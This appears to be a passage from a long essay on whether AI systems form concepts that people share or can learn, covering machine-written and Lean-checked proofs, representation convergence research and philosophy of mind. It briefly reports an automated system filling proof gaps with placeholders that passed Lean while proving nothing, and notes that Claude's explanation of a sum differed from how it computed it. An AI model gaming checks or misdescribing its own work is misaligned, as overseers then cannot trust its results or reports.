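Other models seem to add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. One circle repeats every ten numbers and so tracks the last digit. They argue that the models add by a version of the clock method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) instead found a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple condition, such as the result falling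 in a certain range, and their combined outputs produce the answer.

A person can understand any one of these heuristics immediately, but the whole collection is harder to take in, and there may be no short rule that summarizes it. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the sums had only two or three digits, so the findings are little evidence of how newer models do research mathematics. The main evidence for that is the proofs they write.

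### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians increasingly check long proofs with Lean, a program in which they write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its small core program, the kernel, tests every step against fixed logical rules. As Andreas Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms no matter how the proof was found.

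The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless translation of a conjecture into Lean may therefore be trivially true, and a machine could "prove" it without solving the real problem. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, wrote in a Lean Zulip chat (2025) that he has always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions.

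A proof can also contain hidden gaps. Its author may have added an axiom, left a step unproved or used a shortcut that bypasses the kernel. Maier describes volunteers searching a proof's code for all of these. Park describes two attempts to formalize the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In one, an automated system filled the missing number theory with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. In the other, a team finished, but only by assuming the two deepest results the argument needed. The second version is useful because those assumptions are stated openly in the theorem, where anyone can read them, but it is not a complete proof.

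Even a perfect formal proof may leave people unable to say *why* the theorem is true, partly because of its length. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Human proofs are short because readers fill in steps for themselves. Buzzard recalls one proof in which about eight pages took six months to formalize and ten lines took over a year.

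### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Philosophers argued about proofs of this kind long before AI could write them. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, then used a computer to rule out every arrangement, which nobody could do by hand.

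Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. The computer's part of this proof was not surveyable, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the machine was reliable, as belief in an experimental result does. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a justification for results they can't verify. He thought trusting the computer was similar in form, although people had better reasons to consider the computer reliable.

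Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability matters for checking whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs and left the concept of proof unchanged. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), pointed out that ordinary proofs already depend on long calculations, which people trust because they have found such calculations reliable.

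Proof checkers have made the comparison with Simon less worrying. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a program similar to Lean, so people no longer had to trust the original case-checking code. Mathematicians don't have to trust an AI that writes a Lean proof either, because the proof is checked by a kernel that had no part in finding it. But Gonthier's proof still works by checking cases. The part of Tymoczko's complaint that seems most relevant today is that people can be certain of a result without the understanding a proof used to give them.

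### From one disproof to 722 manuscripts

The unit-distance result of May 2026 shows how a machine's proof can become human knowledge. The problem is to determine how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model used class field towers, a decades-old tool from algebraic number theory, to beat the limit Erdős had conjectured. The tool's use in a problem about points in a plane surprised people. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day, and according to Park they stated explicitly that experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve the argument.

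On 1 August the company released ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each with a formal proof. Scientific American reported that experts who had read the details complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect such omissions. The complaint is also evidence that at least those two proofs depended on concepts people already had.

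On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

It is unclear what share of the results has a complete formal proof. According to the company's repository, many do and some don't. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalized results, which would be 42% of the manuscripts or 81% of the families, depending on what counts as a result. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification.

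Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting what some theorems claimed. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate is probably higher, since few people could have read much of the collection by then. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expected more errors.

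Reports on the ideas are mixed. Researchers quoted by Tom's Hardware found nonsensical explanations, and some results that other people had already proved. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Bad writing is a simpler explanation for this than unfamiliar concepts, since a machine can write badly about ordinary ideas. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the 372 families contain an idea that specialists understood but had not seen before.

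### A proof about quantum computers

In November, a company called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which was posed in 2008. The company's research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day.

The conjecture is roughly that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables stays between 0 and 1 and varies substantially, then at least one variable must have a large influence on it. No single toss has much influence on the average of a thousand coin tosses, but that average hardly varies, so it is not a counterexample.

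This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of its input, and the polynomial has low degree if the algorithm queries the input only a few times. If influential bits always exist, an ordinary computer can read the most influential one, then the next, and soon approximate the quantum answer on most inputs. An exponential quantum advantage would then require inputs with special structure, at least if one measures speed by the number of queries.

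Infobae's *Una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the four final theorems without gaps or added assumptions, and that two independent implementations repeated the check. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. No machine verified the written paper, and one of its theorems relies on a result by other researchers that nobody has formalized.

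Experts seem to have found most of the proof's ingredients familiar, and its new idea looks like one that specialists can learn. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) traces the proof to earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The key step is a new inequality, derived by pairing up binary inputs using determinants, a standard tool of linear algebra. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August read the argument and called it a huge result, though their comments reached the public only through the company. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he doesn't fully understand the proof but believes it is correct, and he credited a group of leading researchers with explaining it.

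### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis is a much harder case. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. He withheld a machine-written prose version of over 250,000 pages because he thought it was unreadable.

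The proof passed its formal checks quickly. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in it a day later. They reported that the theorem is exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, that dozens of people had compiled the code, and that several kernels had accepted the proof. Maier notes that some runs of Lean's default kernel on the full proof were still unfinished on 22 November, although Lean's own checker had by then accepted every file separately.

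虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Claude wrote one of the independent checkers, con-leche. Relying on con-leche alone would be alarming, but other people's kernels gave the same result, and con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof, according to the full statement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026).

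Maier concludes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge says it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to a high order, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, which are known ways of carrying information from one symmetric structure to another. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, but he warns that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

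The building blocks are therefore familiar, but nobody knows whether they are combined in a familiar way. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026). In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a proof that passes the computer check will very probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to work to understand it.

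The detail Lean requires probably doesn't explain the proof's length. Seventeen million lines of code for 250,000 pages of prose is 68 lines per page, not much more than a printed page holds. The argument may be that long, or Claude may write very inefficiently. An earlier result suggests that a much shorter version could exist. When Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven share of zeta zeros on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%, two Anthropic mathematicians restated that proof concisely for experts.

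Human concepts can express everything in the proof, however long it is. The proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so every new definition in it eventually reduces to definitions that people can read. But Claude could have used quite different representations to find the proof, just as it computed 36 + 59 differently from the carrying method it gave in its explanation.

For now, the proof resembles a chess endgame table, which people can state but not hold in mind. Unlike the table, it is an argument, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and a few of them may contain ideas that mathematicians can use to rebuild the rest. Alpöge expects the proof to be massively simplified. Experts had simplified the unit-distance proof by the day it was announced, but fifty years after the four-colour theorem was first proved, it still has no proof that people can check without a computer.

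## Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Researchers have examined only a small part of what goes on inside the most capable AI systems. To guess how familiar the rest is, they need a general reason to expect a machine's concepts to match or differ from human ones. The main reason to expect a match is that the world makes some concepts far more useful than others, so any capable mind should eventually find the useful ones.

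### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis and divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects gears elsewhere in the machine. The second is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries. The third is that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

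Even if Wentworth's hypothesis is right, people may not yet have every natural concept. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, which seems about as natural as a concept can be. A machine could likewise be the first to find a natural concept, so M minus H (the concepts that only the machine has) might be large. But people could probably learn many of these concepts, since many kinds of mind would be able to acquire them.

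### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give part of this idea an exact form. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Write *X*₁ and *X*₂ for two parts of a system and Λ for a latent. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

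Mediation means once you know Λ, you learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either part alone.

Suppose a factory ships light bulbs in pairs of boxes. Both boxes in a pair hold bulbs of the same voltage, either 120 or 230 volts, and a few bulbs in each box break by chance. The voltage is a natural latent because anyone can read it off a bulb from either box, and once they know it, they learn nothing more about the second box by opening the first.

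Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose the driver sometimes drops a pair of boxes. Many broken bulbs in the first box then suggest many in the second, even to someone who knows the voltage. How hard the boxes fell would explain the connection, but nobody could work that out exactly from the number of broken bulbs in one box. If each box held a million bulbs, either count would give a very good estimate, and the system would have an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas, which anyone can estimate closely from one small region.

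### When one agent can translate another's concepts

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who may describe the world in very different ways. The theorem assumes that they divide a system into the same two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent's latent must also satisfy mediation, which means that it fully explains the connection between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

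To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that Alice thinks in terms of voltage, while Bob has never thought about voltage and tracks the batch number instead. Each box reveals the voltage, so the voltage is part of what the boxes have in common. The batch number accounts for everything the boxes have in common, so it must determine the voltage. Bob could make a table that gives the voltage for every batch.

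Alice's latent must be a natural latent if it is to be a function of whichever latent Bob uses. Bob could use a complete description of the first box, or of the second, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of each description only if it can be determined from each box alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one set of tosses has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other (a fair coin toss has one bit). The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

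The theorem is a good reason to expect that people and machines can translate concepts for things they both predict well, such as temperature. It is less reassuring about superhuman AI. If Alice is the machine and Bob is a person, the theorem requires Bob to predict the system as well as Alice does. A machine that is superhuman at prediction breaks this assumption in the areas where it is most likely to have unfamiliar concepts.

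The translation could also be useless in practice. If Bob's latent is a complete description of the first box, the theorem guarantees only that he could compute Alice's latent from the raw data, perhaps by a calculation too long for anyone to follow. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They also suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that connect the parts of a system. That seems plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

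### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Another argument for convergence comes from measurements of trained networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that what we perceive is a shadow of a more fundamental reality.

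"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks leaves it with fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Training also seems to favour simple solutions, which further narrows the choice.

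To test the hypothesis, the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, then the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two models share. For example, suppose they had used three neighbours, and the vision model placed a red sports car nearest to a red bus, a red van and a blue sports car. If the language model placed the red sports car's caption nearest to the captions of the blue sports car, a racing driver and a petrol station, the score for that picture would be 1/3, because the models share only the blue sports car.

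More capable language models tended to agree more with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

### How much of the agreement survives closer measurement

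*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity overstate how alike large networks are. A network describes each picture with a list of numbers, and larger networks tend to use longer lists. When the lists are long compared with the number of pictures, even random numbers can look similar on measures that compare the whole arrangement of pictures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

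Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the data many times, so that the captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeating the whole analysis each time. If *s* is the original score and τ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

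After this correction, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared. On one standard global measure, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were more similar to vision models in which pictures they placed near each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the original without refuting it.

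Even the agreement about neighbours may be quite coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, a red sports car's nearest neighbour might be a bus because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures:

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 pictures | Score with 15 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
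| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With more pictures to choose from, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same model of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of this size, so agreement is still possible on the larger test.

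Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% in larger collections instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is also agreement about broad categories.

Vision and language models seem to organize details differently, even when both have access to many of them. When Koepke and colleagues used machine-written captions of up to 500 words, agreement between the two kinds of model stopped improving at about 100–250 words and stayed well below the agreement between two vision models. The detail that captions leave out may therefore explain only part of the mismatch.

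Researchers still dispute whether language models agree more with vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer show this trend as they get better at reasoning tests, although it partly continues on tests of ordinary language prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both studies find that vision and language models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

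The strongest evidence for convergence comes from an intervention. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models mostly line up after a single rotation. The researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the activity representing part of an image in a model that handles both pictures and text. The second model's output then described the object named by the word as being in that part of the image. So the two models share something that affects their behaviour. But like a probe, the method can find only things that people have already named.

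Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text both seem to separate cars from dogs, but they seem to draw many finer distinctions differently. If machines have concepts that people lack, those concepts are probably more often fine distinctions than broad categories. The evidence for convergence is therefore weakest for fine distinctions, where it would be most useful for judging whether people can understand an AI's concepts.

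Agreement between networks also doesn't have to come from the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticizes inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and argues that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. The networks may also agree because they all learn from photographs and text that people chose to make. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI resemble human intelligence, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

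### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, expects much less overlap. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that most of their disagreements about AI come from this one difference. He reads Yudkowsky as basically rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter most. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at about 10–20%.

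In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and predicted that little inside GPT-3, a language model of the time, would translate into comprehensible human thinking.

But Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth's essay is much milder. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap with human concepts about possible actions, and the least with reflective concepts, which involve the mind's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have nothing like human effort, and so no single notion of ease, and might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He considers human values heavily reflective, since they depend on facts about the person who holds them as well as on the outside world.

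On Yudkowsky's more recent account, a machine could have a familiar model of nature but lack familiar versions of the concepts people use to say what they want. He also thinks more of his disagreement with Wentworth may be about whether developers can direct an AI towards a chosen goal, even if it has the right concept.

One commenter replied that an AI that predicts people well will need to represent human values, because those values affect what people do. Another added that this should include values people claim to have but don't live up to, since these also influence behaviour. This seems right about predicting people. An AI that predicts how long a student will spend on a problem probably has to represent what students find easy. But it could use that concept only when thinking about students, and make its own plans with quite different concepts.

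### Many routes to good predictions

Another objection is that a machine could match people at prediction, and then surpass them, without ever using human concepts. It would have to use them along the way if all concepts lay on a single scale from crude to sophisticated, but concepts can differ in many ways at once. For example, ten yes-or-no properties describe 1,024 kinds of object, and the number of ways to choose which of those kinds belong to a category is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits.

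But most of those categories would be useless. Trees have trunks, leaves, roots and many other properties that tend to occur together, so an agent that groups trees can see a few of these properties and predict the rest. Even an alien would probably form that category. The disagreement is therefore about how many sets of categories are about equally useful, and nobody has a good estimate. Human experience isn't a reliable guide, because people would not notice a useful category they couldn't form. For most of history, they also missed some they could form, such as entropy.

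Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts probably depends on the subject. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI is unlikely to develop alien versions of perceptual concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to recognize dogs than by the features people already use. It argues that alien concepts are very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. The essay also predicts many specialized concepts that are useful only for a particular activity, like "pawn", which nobody would think of before inventing something like chess.

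This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's example, since electrons belong to physics. The two views are compatible if a machine keeps electrons as a useful approximation and also uses a deeper theory, much as physicists still use Newton's laws. The machine-written proofs discussed earlier do not settle the question for mathematics.

According to his host on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the quantum computing pioneer Michael Nielsen thinks that aliens would probably have very different science and technology from ours, not just more advanced versions of them. If so, there may be a great deal of correct science that people would never reach by continuing their own research.

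The same conversation describes how evidence can take a long time to settle which theory to use. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment ruled out some theories of the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, but not all of them, and Michelson apparently believed in the ether until he died. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because they could not see the stars shift during the year. Astronomers did not measure that shift until 1838.

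These cases show that intelligent people can use different ontologies for a long time, even with much the same evidence. But physicists eventually abandoned the ether, and astronomers came to agree that the Earth moves, so these cases are better evidence that convergence is slow than that it never happens. They also involve only people, whose brains are very similar, and we have no alien science to compare with our own.

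### Comparing people with networks

How networks compare with people depends on what the networks learned from. One method of comparison uses an odd-one-out game with three objects. A person who separates a hammer from an apple and a banana is probably considering whether the objects are food. Researchers can work out which dimensions best explain a very large number of such choices.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, from language models and from models that also handle images. They explained the choices with 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and the objects formed groups similar to those in human judgements. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that the similarities between vision and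 language models reflect subtle distinctions that people make.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) found that an image-recognition network relied much more on how objects look, while people relied more on what the objects are. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret, but comparing them directly with human dimensions revealed substantial differences. A network can therefore have a dimension that appears to mean "round things" but apply it differently from people.

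A second method searches for inputs that a network treats as the same but people don't. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a natural picture or sound. They then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity, which made it equivalent to the original for the network's later layers. When the researchers matched activity deep in the network, people usually could not recognize the adjusted noise.

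This difference may not come from a sophisticated concept that people lack, since other networks often failed to recognize the altered pictures and sounds too. Each network seems to be insensitive to some details in its own way, which looks more like an accident of design or training than a discovery about the world.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 study, mentioned earlier, found evidence that networks can learn useful patterns that people can't see. The researchers made small changes to pictures so that a trained network would misclassify them, for example by calling a dog a cat. They then labelled each picture with that wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. To people, the training set looked full of mistakes. Yet the new network was much better than chance at classifying ordinary pictures, including real cats, so the small changes must have contained patterns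 that help to predict what is in a picture.

These patterns meet part of the definition of a concept, since they help solve a task and another network can learn them. Whether people could learn them is unclear. They may also be less valuable than they look, because a tiny change to a picture can reverse them.

### From agreement among machines to agreement with people

Ilyas and colleagues also found that different networks tend to pick up similar patterns that people don't perceive, which is one reason a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. This exposes a gap in many arguments for convergence, because networks can agree with each other without sharing people's concepts. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that two models could converge on the same distinction while people still have no adequate description of it.

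Agreement among networks is still some evidence of agreement with people. Pierucci and colleagues describe a proposal that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain, while features found in only one network may not. Feather and colleagues' finding fits this proposal, since people more easily recognized the pictures and sounds that other networks could recognize. But the proposal doesn't guarantee a match, and the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are an exception, so researchers have to compare each shared feature with human concepts directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) also points out that Huh and colleagues discuss human brains only briefly.

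Most of these comparisons also involve models trained on human language or on pictures that people had labelled. A language model that groups apples with bananas may have learned to do so from what millions of people have written about fruit, so its agreement with people is weak evidence that a mind without access to human writing would group them the same way.

Systems trained by self-play or on raw measurements provide a fairer test. AlphaZero learned familiar chess concepts, such as king safety, which is probably the best evidence that people and machines can reach the same concepts independently, although much of the network remains unexplained. KataGo, however, misjudged surrounded groups in a way that people easily avoid. The physics network Walrus seems to share our concept of a vortex, but many of its other features match no known quantity. The comparison of models of molecules and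 materials didn't include people.

All of these systems are specialists, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that have to do many different tasks well. A specialist may find shortcuts that work in its own field but have little to do with the rest of the world. The broadest systems have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. To separate the influence of the world from that of human culture, researchers would need a broadly capable system trained on neither human text nor human labels, and nobody appears to have built one.

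## Whether people can learn a concept that only the machine has

If capable machines develop concepts that people lack, people might still be able to learn them. Philosophers disagree about whether there could be concepts that humans can never grasp. Researchers have run experiments on the more modest question of whether lessons from a machine can make people better at a task.

### Three arguments about what minds can grasp

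Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a way of thinking wholly untranslatable into our own makes no sense. He assumed that a way of thinking comes with a language, so beings who thought in an utterly alien way would speak a language whose sentences were mostly true but impossible for us to translate. But we explain what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, Davidson thought, we don't know what we are claiming when we call these beings' sentences true.

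He was also doubtful about partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with one mast in a different place. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word differently from us. We can only tell which by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. On this view, a machine could have some concepts that we lack, but we could only recognize them against a large background of shared ones.

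Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds, so they could never understand general relativity. One of them could argue, as Davidson did, that it makes no sense to speak of truths beyond their concepts, but we know he would be wrong. Adults might be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind.

Davidson's argument is also weaker for neural networks than for speakers of a foreign language, because researchers can find a structure inside a network and measure its effects before they can translate it. Such a structure counts as a concept under the definition used for AlphaZero if a second network gets better at a task after receiving it, although a follower of Davidson might call it just a mechanism.

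The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being can. He argues partly from computing, where any computer that can do a few basic operations can run every program that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks the same is true of brains, so an AI could think faster and remember more than people, but could not have a kind of thought that people are unable to have. People can extend their memory and speed with paper and computers.

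However, someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. Evaluating one chess position with AlphaZero's network takes more than a billion multiplications. A person who did one every ten seconds would get the correct evaluation after about 450 years, but wouldn't know why the position was good. Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing and thinks people can do both, so the universality of computers isn't enough to support his conclusion. He also needs evidence that people can find an explanation of anything that can be explained. Past successes are weak evidence of this because they include only the explanations people managed to find.

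Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a concept of that property. Monkeys can't form the concept of an electron, and McGinn expects some properties to be closed to people too, because human brains also evolved with particular abilities and limits. His main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We can observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, so he doubts that people can form a concept of what connects them. A machine that forms concepts in other ways might not share this limit.

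Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys are a poor comparison, since a monkey can't understand a question about electrons. People have language and can ask the questions that McGinn thinks they can't answer. This is a good reason to doubt that we are like the monkeys, but Nagel's nine-year-olds could ask why a clock runs slow on a fast spaceship and still fail to follow the answer. None of the three arguments seems to settle whether permanently inaccessible concepts exist.

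### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a network outnumber the descriptions that people could ever write. They treat the network's activity as a list of exact numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states, and they define a property as any set of those states. For example, the states in which a language model represents Paris form one property, but most properties are arbitrary sets.

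A description is a finite string of symbols, which can include words, formulas and code, so we can put all descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. But no numbered list can cover every property. We can number some of the states as well, and build a new property that includes state 1 exactly when the first description excludes it, state 2 exactly when the second does, and so on. The new property differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description on the list matches it.

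This argument doesn't show that any network has a concept people can't express. It also applies to a mercury thermometer, if we treat the height of the mercury as an exact number. There are more sets of heights than descriptions, but nobody would conclude that a thermometer has concepts beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues recognize this limit and leave experiments to determine which properties a trained network uses.

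A real network has only finitely many states, so a long enough list could describe any property. Its program and stored numbers also completely describe how it draws every distinction. Each distinction it draws therefore has a finite description, though perhaps not one that a person could understand.

The remaining argument is that most properties of even a small layer can have descriptions too long for a person to read. If a layer has *N* possible states, it has 2^*N* possible properties, but there are fewer than 2^(*N* − 10) descriptions shorter than *N* − 10 bits, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description that short. A layer of only 40 neurons, each either on or off, has about 1.1 trillion states, so nearly all its properties need descriptions of about 1.1 trillion bits. As ordinary text, each description would take about 170 years to read at 250 words a minute without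 a break.

A network could not use most of these properties. A language model with 32 billion stored numbers of two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, so descriptions of the distinctions it makes don't have to be much longer than that. But 64 gigabytes of text would take about 80 years to read, and nobody knows how much shorter the best description of a particular distinction would be.

Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* similarly argues that some patterns in materials or biology may be stable and useful but too complex for a person to hold in mind. Science has mostly succeeded by finding patterns that fit into short formulas. The post's example of an exception is human language, which AI learned to use without anyone writing down simple laws for it.

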